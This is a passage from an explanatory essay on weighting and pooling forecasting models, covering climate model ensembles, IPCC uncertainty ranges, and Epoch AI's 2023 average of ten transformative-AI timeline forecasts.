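The denominator is the repetition count R(i) from the independence weights, with σ_S as the radius of similarity. The new numerator uses D(i), the distance between model i and the observations. D(i) is unrelated to the radius here, and σ_D sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The analyst then divides each weight by the total, as before.

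In the talk *Weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner (2021) illustrated the formula with extreme cases. A simulation of Westeros, the fictional continent in *Game of Thrones*, would be so far from observations of Earth that its weight would be zero. A perfect model unrelated to any other would get a weight of 1 before the final division.

To calculate D, Brunner and colleagues compared maps of each model's climate from 1980 to 2014 with the average of two *reanalyses*, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a weather model. They used five diagnostics:

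| Diagnostic | What it compares | Share of D |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature trend | How fast each place warmed | 50% |
| Temperature anomaly | Which places are warmer or cooler than the global mean | about 13% |
| Temperature variability | How much temperature varies from year to year | about 13% |
| Pressure anomaly | Where sea-level pressure is above or below the global mean | about 13% |
| Pressure variability | How much pressure varies from year to year | about 13% |

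For each diagnostic, they measured the difference between the model's map and the observed one and divided it by the median difference across all the models so that the units cancelled. They then combined the five results. They removed the global mean from two of the diagnostics because, as far as anyone can tell, being a degree too warm everywhere does not change how much future warming a model projects.

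The temperature trend correlates best with future warming, but it is also the noisiest diagnostic, which is a reason not to use it alone. Weather is chaotic, so runs of one model from slightly different starting points have different trends, and Brunner and colleagues found that these differed about as much as the trends of different models. A model could therefore match the observed trend by luck, but it is much less likely to match the trend, the year-to-year variability and the pressure patterns all by luck. However, a broad set of diagnostics usually narrows the projections less than a single one would.

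The choice of σ_D strongly affects how much the models' weights differ, but not the order of the models. Suppose one model lies at a distance of 0.6 from the observations and another at 1.0. If σ_D is 2, the closer model gets only 1.2 times the weight of the other. At 0.43, the value that Brunner and colleagues used, it gets 32 times the weight, and at 0.2 nearly nine million times.

### Treating one model as the truth

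Climate scientists choose σ_D with a *perfect-model test*, because they can't yet check projections for 2100 against the real climate. They take one model out of the ensemble and treat its output as the real world. Its simulation of 1980 to 2014 serves as the observations, which they use to calculate D and the weights for the remaining models. Then they compare the weighted projection with the removed model's simulated future, which they didn't use to calculate the weights. They repeat this with every model in turn.

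To set σ_D, Brunner and colleagues checked how often the hidden future fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted distribution. A well-calibrated range should contain it 80% of the time. A smaller σ_D concentrates the weight on fewer models and narrows the range, so they chose the smallest value that kept at least 80% of the hidden futures inside. This value ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 across the two emission scenarios and two future periods they studied, and they used the average, 0.43. Methods that instead choose the value that best predicts the hidden model's warming tend to pick a small σ_D and give ranges that are too narrow.

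Model dependence can distort this test. If a model has a close relative in the ensemble, the relative will match both its past and its future, so strict weighting will look better than it would be for the real climate, which has no relative in the archive. Knutti and colleagues ran a version of the test for Arctic sea ice, with a range meant to contain 90% of the perfect models, and got a minimum σ_D of 0.37. When they included only one model per institution, the minimum rose to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider. They kept the lower value, partly because they thought the higher one might be too cautious.

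The problem would be worse for AI forecasts. Anyone who treated the AI Futures Model as the truth would probably find that METR's simplified version predicts it well.

In a second test, Brunner and colleagues used CMIP6 models to predict 27 models from the older CMIP5, treating each CMIP5 model in turn as the truth. They left out the CMIP6 models most directly related to the one being predicted. Their measure of skill compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, so a distribution scores badly if it is off-centre or needlessly wide. Weighting improved skill by about 17% on average compared with equal weights, but in about 15% of cases it made the forecast worse, by up to about 25%.

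The worst case was MIROC-ESM, a Japanese model. Its simulated past led the weights to favour models with less warming, but its own future was warmer than the unweighted average. The largest gains often came from models that were far from the rest of the ensemble and tended to stay that way in the future. Brunner and colleagues doubt that the real climate is such an outlier, partly because modellers adjust their models to match it. The average gain may therefore overstate how much weighting improves real projections.

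### What the weights changed

When real observations replaced the perfect model, GFDL-ESM4 performed best and got about four times the weight it would have had in a plain average. The three worst models got less than a twentieth of an equal share. Every model with a transient climate response above 2.5 °C got less than an equal share, although the formula has no rule about sensitivity. Independence made a large difference in a few cases. MIROC6 was below average on performance alone, but it is so unlike the other models that its combined weight was above average.

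In SSP5-8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, the mean projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 fell from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. The likely range, which has a 66% chance of containing the outcome, narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C. Nearly all the narrowing came from the top of the range, as one would expect if the weights were mainly reducing the influence of hot models. In SSP1-2.6, a scenario with strong cuts in emissions, the mean fell by only 0.1 °C, to 1 °C, and the likely range narrowed by 24%.

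Other researchers who used the observed warming trend reached similar conclusions. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the trend also makes up half of D.

### When wrong weights do worse than equal ones

The squared error of an equal-weight average can't exceed the average squared error of the individual models. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, derives this by showing that the models' average squared error equals their variance around their own mean plus the squared error of that mean. The three forecasts from the first section, 2029, 2031 and 2036, have a mean of 2032. If the event happens in 2033, their average squared error is 9.7, of which 8.7 is variance among the forecasts and 1 is the squared error of the mean. If the event happens in 2045, their average squared error is 177.7 and the mean's squared error is 169. Averaging removes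 the same 8.7 in both cases, but that is only about 5% of the error in the second, where all the models are wrong in the same direction.

Weighting models can make their average more accurate than equal weighting does, but bad weights can reduce accuracy by more than good weights improve it. Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) showed this with a simplified model of climate change in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, and found that the risk is greatest when natural variability is high. To see why bad weights can do so much harm, suppose two models have independent errors with variances 1 and 2. If the better model gets weight w and the other gets 1 − w, the error variance of the weighted average is w² + 2(1 − w)².

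| Weight on the better model | Error variance | Compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (the optimum) | 0.67 | 11% lower |
| 1/2 (equal) | 0.75 | |
| 1/3 (the optimum reversed) | 1.00 | 33% higher |

Compared with equal weighting, assigning the optimal weights to the wrong models raises the error variance by three times as much as assigning them correctly lowers it. This ratio is the same whatever the two variances are. The error variance is a quadratic function of w, and the reversed weight is twice as far from the optimum as the equal weight, so its excess over the minimum is four times as large. These weights therefore give a lower expected error variance than equal ones only if the chance of having picked the better model is above 75%.

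If both models also share an error with variance 1, all three variances in the table rise by 1, because any weights that sum to 1 leave the shared error unchanged. The best possible weights then improve on equal weights by less than 5%.

Weather agencies have enough past forecasts to test how much data good weights require. Weigel describes an experiment with two systems that forecast temperatures a season ahead. Averaging them equally beat either system alone, and weights based on 40 years of retrospective forecasts did better still. But with fewer than 20 years of data, the weights were so uncertain that equal weighting did better. Few models of AI progress have more than a few years of forecasts to check, and successive years of a single trend provide less evidence than separate seasons do.

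The climate model that best matches the past may not be the one that best predicts the future. Modellers have already used the observations to adjust their models, so a good match is partly a result of that adjustment. Some processes that hardly matter today, such as the release of carbon from warming soils, could become important later. Weigel cites several studies that found only a weak relation between how well models simulate the present climate and what they project. Models also rank differently depending on the variable, the region and the measure of error.

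Li, Zhang and Jiang, in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant*, tested several measures of past performance for weighting models' projections of summer temperatures in China, using runs of three climate models as the truth. Weights based on the regional temperature trend improved the projections most, while weights based on the average past climate didn't improve them at all. Trends at single grid points were too noisy to be useful. This supports the heavy weight that Brunner and colleagues gave to the trend, but the result is for one variable in one region.

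The most serious limitation of a perfect-model test for judging dependent models is that it cannot detect an error that all the models share. The pretend truth comes from the same kind of model as the forecasts, so if every model leaves out some process that speeds up warming, the pretend truth leaves it out too, and the weighted forecasts will pass the test.

Suppose the perfect-model test has correctly tuned an 80% range, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the real world adds an independent error, shared by all the models, with the same variance. The range will then contain the truth only about 64% of the time, although the test will still show 80%. Using CMIP5 models as the truth helps only a little, because many CMIP6 models descend from them and both generations may lack the same processes.

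### The defenders' replies

Knutti and colleagues answer the general doubts with the example of Arctic sea ice, where equal weighting is hard to justify. Some models have almost no September ice today, and others have more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Neither kind can give a sensible date for an ice-free Arctic, and this is clear without a long record of forecasts. Knutti and colleagues therefore suggest asking which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity, instead of which model is best. A model may then deserve a low weight for sea ice and a high one for another quantity.

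They also think that critics exaggerate the harm from using irrelevant diagnostics. Weights unrelated to the projection are effectively random, and random weights change little in a large ensemble. If n models have independent errors of variance s², their equal-weight average has error variance s²/n. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, the average variance rises to 2s²/(n + 1). The increase is about 0.03s² for 33 models but 0.13s² for five. The argument is therefore much stronger for CMIP than for AI forecasting, where an ensemble may have only a handful of members.

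They also argue that equal weighting is itself a choice, and that it gives poor models as much weight as good ones. The IPCC guidance noted that climate scientists had long been selecting models by discarding the previous generation whenever a new one arrived. That practice is also questionable if nobody knows how to tell good models from bad.

The defenders concede most of the objection about common errors. Knutti and colleagues say that shared flaws limit what a perfect-model test can establish, and that a method must pass this test before anyone relies on it. A real forecast test, such as using data up to 1990 to predict 2020, would be better, but they consider this rarely possible because the early records are short or poor, the warming signal takes decades to stand out from natural variability, and modellers have already seen the later data. They ask anyone who weights models to publish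 the unweighted results too, explain why each diagnostic should matter, and check whether other reasonable choices give a similar answer.

In a newer approach, Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026, *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*) look for sets of weights that make the weighted average match the observations, instead of scoring each model separately. Copies of a model then need no separate correction. In their experiments, they added up to ten copies of one model to an ensemble that also contained a different one. Scoring the models separately gave the copies almost all the weight, whereas scoring the average left the other model's weight unchanged.

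This approach can mislead because averages vary less than the individual models, so the range narrows even without evidence. With 38 CMIP6 models, the unweighted 90% range of warming was already about 1.36 times as wide as the range of the weighted averages before Grusdt and colleagues used any evidence to choose the weights. They therefore recommend reporting the range both before and after using the evidence, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from the evidence.

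The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest, and Reto Knutti is an author on both. Weigel and colleagues don't rule out good weights for climate projections, and Knutti and colleagues accept that equal weighting may be safest when nobody knows which diagnostics matter. Nobody knows this for most forecasts of AI progress. A model might closely match the recent growth of compute or time horizons, but no one has yet shown that such a match makes its predicted date for the automation of AI research more accurate.

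## How the IPCC turned model spread into stated uncertainty

Someone planning a sea wall needs a range of warming and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. An ensemble provides an average and a spread, but turning the spread into a probability requires an assumption about how the models relate to the real climate. In *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) therefore distinguish the ensemble's spread from *model uncertainty*, which is how wrong the models could be about the real climate, including any errors they share. They warn that researchers often treat the spread as if it were the whole uncertainty.

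### Two readings of an ensemble

Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, put the two views of independent models described earlier into equations. For "truth plus error", with m(i) for a model's result and T for the truth, the equation is

m(i) = T + e(i)

They call the other view, in which reality is like one more model, "statistically indistinguishable". Here M is the centre of the distribution, roughly what modellers believe on average:

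m(i) = M + e(i), T = M + e(T)

If all the errors are independent, with standard deviation σ, the average of n truth-plus-error models typically misses the truth by about σ/√n. If the models are instead indistinguishable from the truth, adding models brings the average closer to M rather than to the truth. The average's error then has variance σ² + σ²/n, so its typical size never falls below σ.

| Models averaged | Typical error, truth plus error | Typical error, indistinguishable |
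|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.41σ |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 1.10σ |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 1.02σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 1.00σ |

The choice greatly affects the stated range. For RCP8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas concentrations, 39 CMIP5 models project an average warming of 3.7 °C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. The truth-plus-error reading gives a 90% range of about 3.5 to 3.9 °C, while the indistinguishable reading gives roughly the models' own range, 2.6 to 4.8 °C.

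*Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) compared averages of random subsets of the CMIP3 models with observed surface temperatures. The error fell considerably over the first five models, hardly changed after ten, and levelled off at more than half of its starting value. Under the truth-plus-error reading, averaging 22 models would have cut the error to about a fifth of its starting value. The indistinguishable reading predicts that it levels off at 71%, which is much closer to what the paper found. A level between 50% and 71% would mean that reality lies somewhat nearer the centre of the ensemble than a typical model does.

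### Testing the spread with rank histograms

A *rank histogram* tests whether observations are statistically indistinguishable from model results. For example, if four models estimate that a town has warmed by 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 °C, and the measured warming is 1.0 °C, the observation ranks fourth of the five values in ascending order. If observations are indistinguishable from model results, the observation is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, so over 100 towns it should take each rank about 20 times. The table shows invented counts for four kinds of ensemble.

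| Ensemble | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 21 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Too narrow | 37 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 37 |
| Too wide | 6 | 23 | 41 | 24 | 6 |
| Too cool | 5 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 42 |

Observations often fall outside an ensemble that is too narrow, and usually fall near the middle of one that is too wide.

By the same counting, the truth falls outside the range of n models with probability 2/(n + 1), even if it is another draw from the same distribution as the models. That probability is under 10% for 20 models but 50% for three. If three AI models forecast 2029, 2031 and 2036 for some event, and the truth were a fourth draw from the same distribution, there would be a 50% chance that the event would come before 2029 or after 2036.

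Annan and Hargreaves published this test for CMIP3 in 2010, using maps of temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure. The histograms were nearly flat, and where they weren't, the ensemble looked slightly too wide. In their 2011 talk, they concluded that the ensemble fits the indistinguishable reading fairly well, and that this also holds for simulations of the last ice age, although few models had run that experiment.

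This is decent evidence for the indistinguishable reading, but the test is less powerful than you would expect from the number of observations. Neighbouring points on a map have similar errors, so thousands of them may carry only as much information as a few independent ones. Annan and Hargreaves estimate that CMIP3 has 4.6 effective dimensions for temperature, 7.5 for rainfall and 3.4 for pressure. With so few, the test can detect a badly wrong spread but probably not a moderately wrong one.

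A flat histogram can also be misleading, as *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) points out. Suppose an ensemble is too cool in half the world and too warm in the other half. In the first half, the observation takes the five places, from coolest to warmest, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 times. In the second half, the counts are reversed. The combined histogram is flat, with 40 in every place, even though the ensemble is wrong everywhere. Correlation between members also affects the histogram, which is a problem for any ensemble whose members share code.

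### "Likely" in the Fifth Assessment Report

If the indistinguishable reading were exactly right, the models' 5 to 95% range would contain the outcome about 90% of the time. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. But for global warming late this century, Collins and colleagues called the range only "likely", which means at least 66%.

How much wider this makes the distribution is easy to work out if it is normal. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean and 66% within 0.954. If a range that spans 1.645σ on either side is to hold only 66%, the new standard deviation σ′ must satisfy

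0.954σ′ = 1.645σ, so σ′ = 1.72σ

For RCP8.5, the 90% range grows from 2.6–4.8 °C to about 1.8–5.6 °C, and the chance of warming above 4.8 °C rises from 5% to 17%. The variance nearly triples, so about two-thirds of the judged uncertainty comes from sources that the model spread does not include.

A factor of 1.72 is the most widening that "likely" allows, since the word covers any probability from 66 to 100%. A reader who took it to mean 80% would widen the distribution by a factor of only 1.28. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report removed this ambiguity by describing the earlier method as treating the 5–95% range as a 17–83% range, which contains exactly 66% of the probability.

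In most of the scenarios Collins and colleagues used, a model's transient climate response largely determines its warming by 2100. The IPCC had assessed a likely range for that response from several kinds of evidence, and it was about the same as the models' 5–95% range. Because that range was only "likely" to contain the true response, Collins and colleagues could hardly call the models' 5–95% range for warming "very likely", so they downgraded it. They also wanted to allow for uncertainty in how strongly gases and particles heat the planet. They did not derive the 66% from a formula, and they describe the ranges as an expert assessment that is "not probabilistic".

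The effect is clearest where the IPCC converted counts of models into likelihood terms. The last column below gives the probability from a normal distribution with the same mean as the models and 1.72 times their standard deviation. Warming is measured from 1850–1900, and the scenarios run from RCP2.6, with strong cuts in emissions, to RCP8.5.

| Event by 2081–2100 | Share of models | IPCC wording | Widened normal |
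|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 °C in RCP2.6 | 22% | Unlikely (0–33%) | 28% |
| Above 2 °C in RCP4.5 | 79% | More likely than not (over 50%) | 68% |
| Above 2 °C in RCP6.0 | 100% | Likely (66–100%) | 82% |
| Above 4 °C in RCP8.5 | 62% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | 60% |

All the models projected warming above 2 °C under RCP6.0, but the IPCC called that outcome only "likely". The widened distribution matches its wording in all four cases, so the IPCC seems to have applied the judgment consistently.

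A stated range also depends on what researchers hold fixed. The previous assessment, in 2007, used a likely range from 40% below to 60% above the models' mean, which for a mean of 3.7 °C would be 2.2 to 5.9 °C. Collins and colleagues got a narrower range for high emissions mainly because their scenarios specify the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The older scenarios specified emissions, so the range had to cover uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans would absorb. Climate scientists had not become more certain about that absorption. Similarly, forecasts of AI progress that assume no government will slow development are narrower because they leave out uncertainty about whether one will.

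### More evidence in the Sixth

By the Sixth Assessment Report (2021), widening the models' range no longer looked adequate for global temperature. The hot models had moved the whole ensemble upwards, so a wider range would still be centred too high. The IPCC also found the older method inconsistent. Because the method ignored recent observations, the Fifth Report had to lower its near-term projections separately, and these no longer joined up smoothly with the long-term ones.

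The IPCC brought in two other sources of evidence. One was a set of projections that researchers had constrained with observations, for instance by giving less weight to models that had warmed too fast in recent decades. It averaged the ranges from three published methods of this kind, all of which were narrower than the raw ranges.

The other was a very simple climate model, called an emulator, that turns an assessed climate sensitivity into a projection. It needs two numbers. The first, α, is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and the second, κ, is how much heat the deep ocean takes up per degree. If doubled carbon dioxide traps an extra 4 watts per square metre, then

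α = 4/(climate sensitivity)
κ = 4/(transient climate response) − α

With a sensitivity of 3 °C and a transient response of 1.8 °C, α is 1.33 and κ is 0.89. While the planet is still warming, its temperature rise is roughly the extra heating divided by α + κ, so 6 watts per square metre would give 2.7 °C. The IPCC put the sensitivity at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Running the emulator across these sensitivities gives a range of warming that doesn't depend on how many hot models are in the archive.

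This clearly improves on widening the spread by judgment alone, but the sources of evidence overlap. All three constrained projections start from the CMIP6 archive, and methods of this kind rely on observed warming. The assessed sensitivity also draws partly on observed warming, along with evidence from ancient climates and the physics of individual processes. Agreement between the constrained projections and the emulator is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, but stronger than agreement among the CMIP6 models, because the evidence from ancient climates and process studies could have contradicted the models.

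For most other quantities, the IPCC went back to calling the models' 5–95% range "likely". It says this follows the Fifth Report's approach to global temperature, but Collins and colleagues had applied that rule only to global mean temperature, where separate evidence on the transient response supported it. For most other variables, they gave the standard deviation only as an indication of spread. Nobody had shown that the same widening is right for, say, rainfall over land. It is probably better than no widening, but there is less evidence for it than there was for global mean temperature, even though both ranges are called "likely".

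The Sixth Report also describes a test of whether shared code explains the missing uncertainty. Researchers resampled the CMIP5 models, treating any two with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one model. This changed the mean and range of global warming by much less than 0.1 °C, though it substantially changed how far the models agreed about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. So the main reason to widen the range for global temperature is that the models might all be missing the same things.

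### Is the spread only a lower bound?

A more basic objection applies to any probability read from an ensemble of opportunity. A sample tells us about a population only if we know what the population is and how the sample was drawn. Knutti and colleagues point out that climate models have no such population, because nobody has defined the space of possible models or a distance within it. It is therefore meaningless to say that the archive covers 90% of that space, or 10%. Most centres also submit only their best model, so the ensemble is a collection of best estimates. To explore the extremes, a centre would have to submit a model it considered less plausible.

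The objection had practical consequences in CMIP3, where the scenario with the highest emissions appeared to have less uncertainty in 2100 than two scenarios with lower emissions, although uncertainty should grow with warming. This happened because fewer models had run the highest scenario. When Knutti and colleagues kept only the models that had run all three, the uncertainty of the lower scenarios shrank considerably.

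On this view, the spread covers only the possibilities that somebody has built into a model. Possibilities that the models leave out, such as a large release of methane from frozen deposits under the sea, can only add to the uncertainty, so the spread is a lower bound on it. Varying the parameters of a single model gives an even weaker bound.

I think "lower bound" is too strong as a general rule, though.

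The CMIP3 spread was, if anything, slightly too wide for the present climate, and the raw CMIP6 range of warming was wider than the ranges constrained by observations. An ensemble can exaggerate uncertainty if it includes models that other evidence makes implausible, so its spread is a lower bound on uncertainty only when every model in it is still credible.

Critics could also say that a poorly supported probability is worse than none. Higgins, Du and Smith (2018), in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, give some support to this. They used a simple chaotic equation to stand in for the real world, built four imperfect models of it, and fitted the settings that turn the models' output into probabilities. The fitted settings barely changed between datasets of 2,048 past forecasts and outcomes, but they varied widely between datasets of 40, and forecasts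 based on the smaller datasets often scored about one bit worse, equivalent to giving the actual outcome half as much probability. They conclude that with so few outcomes and no perfect model, a single combined probability forecast can be expected to mislead.

The argument for publishing a judged range is that people will make decisions with or without one. If the IPCC published only the individual results, many readers would treat the spread as the uncertainty. A planner who built for 4.8 °C of warming in RCP8.5 would accept a 17% risk of greater warming while believing the risk was 5%. A judged range at least corrects in the direction that the known omissions suggest, and readers who disagree with the size of the correction can substitute their own. This argument seems right for global temperature, where separate evidence on the transient climate response helped to set the size. The case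 for widening AI forecasts is at least as strong, but there is no equivalent evidence to show by how much.

### Calibrating the range on past errors

A different approach sets the width of the range from measured forecast errors. Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Climate Projections with Conformal Ensembles*, do this with *conformal prediction*, a method for putting ranges around the output of any forecasting procedure. They fit a function that predicts observations from the models' output, then measure its errors on past data they didn't use for fitting. The sizes of those errors determine the range for new predictions.

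Suppose there are 19 such misses, sorted from smallest to largest. If the next miss comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of 20 places among them, as in a rank histogram. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th is therefore 18/20, or 90%. If the 18th miss is 0.4 °C, the 90% range is the prediction plus or minus 0.4 °C. The guarantee doesn't require the models to be independent or even good, though bad models produce large misses and therefore a wide range.

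Harris and Sriver used whole maps of monthly temperature and rainfall from about 20 to 32 CMIP6 models, depending on the variable, and generally held out 200 cases. In perfect-model tests of a moderate-emissions scenario, their ranges did better than the spread between models over every time horizon and in most places.

The method assumes that the misses are *exchangeable* over time, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, this requires the relation between models and observations to stay much the same. Harris and Sriver find that this approximately holds in their tests, but their observations end in March 2024 and their projections run to 2099. If the models lack a process that only matters in a much warmer world, past misses will not show it, and perfect-model tests have the blind spot described earlier.

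The amount of data is also an obstacle for AI forecasting. A 90% range needs at least nine past misses, and with exactly nine it extends as far as the largest. A two-thirds range needs only two. Forecasters could probably collect enough misses for the growth of training compute or for benchmark scores. But most would come from years when people did nearly all AI research, so they may be a poor guide to how large misses will be once AI does much of it.

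## Epoch AI's 2023 average of ten AI forecasts

In January 2023, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a review of ten forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The review was an early attempt to average AI timeline models using explicit weights. The forecasts are now far out of date, but Epoch published them along with the weights, so anyone can check how the averaging affected the result.

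Epoch split the ten forecasts into five from explicit models and five judgments by people who could use any evidence, including the models. Eight staff members then weighted each forecast. A model's weight represented the probability that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and a judgment's weight represented the probability that the forecaster was well calibrated on this problem. Epoch averaged the eight sets of weights, then used a linear pool to combine the models' forecasts and a log-odds pool to combine the judgments.

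### The outside-view models

The staff gave the most weight to biological anchors, Cotra's model based on the brain's computing capacity. It is an *inside-view* model, built on details such as hardware prices and algorithmic progress. An *outside-view* model leaves out most of those details and starts from how often similar events have happened.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built the outside-view model that Epoch's staff trusted most. It imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and who hears once a year how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next k years is

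k/(X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule of succession, the classic version of this method, sets X to 2. With 64 years of failure by 2020, it gives a 16/81 (20%) chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this because it implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Comparisons with other ambitious technologies suggested a first-year chance nearer 1 in 300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 16/379 (4%).

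Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, which gave about 15%. These estimates are higher than the one based on years because both inputs were growing fast, so many trials would occur by 2036. Mixing the three versions, with a starting weight of 10% on AGI being impossible, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson set the mixing weights by intuition, and other plausible inputs gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

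One of the other two outside-view models estimates what share of the necessary insights researchers have already had and assumes the rest will arrive at a steady rate. The other uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past shifts to much faster growth. The fifth model, an inside-view one, estimates when people will be able to simulate a whole human brain on a computer.

The judgments included a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the community forecast on the website Metaculus, and Cotra's personal forecast. Epoch also used forecasts by eight members of Samotsvety (2023), a team with a strong forecasting record, and by Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra and Davidson worked.

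| Forecast | Probability by 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Economic shifts | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models, linear pool** | 27% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
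| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgments, log-odds pool** | 57% | 2045 | |

### Redoing the sum

The printed rows give a slightly different answer for the models:

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 = 28.9%

Epoch published 27%, probably because of the method described in its appendix. Most forecasters had given probabilities for only a few years, so Epoch fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each forecast and pooled the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three or more points. The other years have similar gaps. The rows give about 6% by 2030 and 51% by 2100, while Epoch published 8% and 54%.

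Atkinson, a co-author of the review, fitted the same kind of curve, a gamma distribution, to each Samotsvety member's forecast. The pooled probability for 2050 fell from 63% to 59%, and the one for 2100 rose from 82% to 89%. Part of the rise may come from the curve's shape, because a gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%, while two of the eight forecasters thought AGI might never arrive because a catastrophe could come first. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a more flexible curve that matches the stated points exactly.

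The fit was worst for Karnofsky, who had given probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to only the last two figures and got 24% by 2030. Karnofsky's first figure doesn't rule that out, but someone who thought the chance was 24% by 2030 would be very unlikely to say only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch did warn that the curve would miss important parts of Karnofsky's view.

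### Which pool?

A log-odds pool of the models with the same rows and weights gives 24% by 2050, about five points below the linear pool. Both pools give 57% for the judgments.

The pools diverge most when the forecasts differ by a large factor and lie on the same side of 50%. With equal weights, forecasts of 47% and 11% average to 29% in a linear pool and 25% in a log-odds pool. If the lower forecast were 0.1%, the linear pool would drop only to 24%, but the log-odds pool would drop to 3%. The pools can agree even when forecasts are far apart. The models' forecasts for 2100 range from 15% to 88%, but both pools give 51% because the forecasts above and below 50% offset each other.

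Epoch defends the linear pool on the grounds that each model starts from different assumptions. The overall probability is then the sum of each model's probability multiplied by the chance that its assumptions are right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case for someone who thinks one model is roughly right but doesn't know which. It also objects that log-odds pools can break the rule that the probabilities of separate outcomes add up. In Epoch's data, subtracting the log-odds pool for 2030 from the one for 2050 gives an 18% chance of arrival between those years, but pooling the log odds for that interval directly gives 16%. The linear pool gives about 23% either way.

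Epoch averaged the log odds of the judgment-based forecasts because each forecaster had presumably considered all the evidence, and because it regarded this as good forecasting practice. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests why this might work, using a simulation of experts who watch the same process unfold and each stop at a random time. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so averaging log odds did better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. The simulation seems a fair picture of forecasters who read the same AI news.

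Neither pool can give the right answer when experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and separate evidence moves each to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so the combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1 and the probability should be 10%. Both pools give 25%. An average is therefore more appropriate when the experts' evidence overlaps heavily, which it usually does in AI forecasting.

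The linear pool suits Epoch's models less well than the argument for it implies, because the models' assumptions aren't mutually exclusive. For example, simulated brains and trained AI systems are two routes to transformative AI. If their chances of success by 2050 are 47% and 25%, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be below 47%, but averaging them gives 36%. Epoch recognised that the brain model fits awkwardly and gave it a weight of only 0.03. The semi-informative priors model is a larger problem, because Davidson offered it as a starting point for people to update with more detailed evidence. Averaging it with biological anchors treats the starting point and some of the evidence for updating it as rival theories.

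Epoch also scaled the weights to sum to 1, which leaves no probability that all five models are wrong.

### Counting biological anchors twice

With equal weights, the five models average 20% by 2050. If someone republished biological anchors under another name, the average of the six would be 24%, so equal weighting fails the duplicate test that climate scientists use. Epoch's trust weights could pass the test, because two identical models have the same chance of being right and a careful staff member would split the weight between them, leaving the average unchanged. But this relies on the staff noticing the copy, and Epoch describes no separate correction for dependence.

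Epoch's weights already gave biological anchors as much influence as four entries would have in an equally weighted average. Epoch chose this deliberately, but its staff disagreed about how much weight the model should get. The person who trusted it most gave it a weight of 0.83, which would put the linear pool at about 41% by 2050, while the person who trusted it least gave it 0.14, which would put the pool at 16%. Epoch warned that its combined timelines were sensitive to the weights and "even more so" to the pooling method. For the models' 2050 figure, at least, the weights matter far more, since changing them moves the result by 25 points and changing the pooling method moves it by five.

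The two models with the most weight also share inputs. For the compute version of semi-informative priors, Davidson took past and projected hardware prices and a high-end spending forecast from a draft of Cotra's report. One variant also used Cotra's estimate of the computation that evolution performed. Davidson found that the variants based on biology gave results broadly similar to those of the other methods, and thought this seemed to make the findings more robust. But some of that similarity arose because the variants used the same prices and spending.

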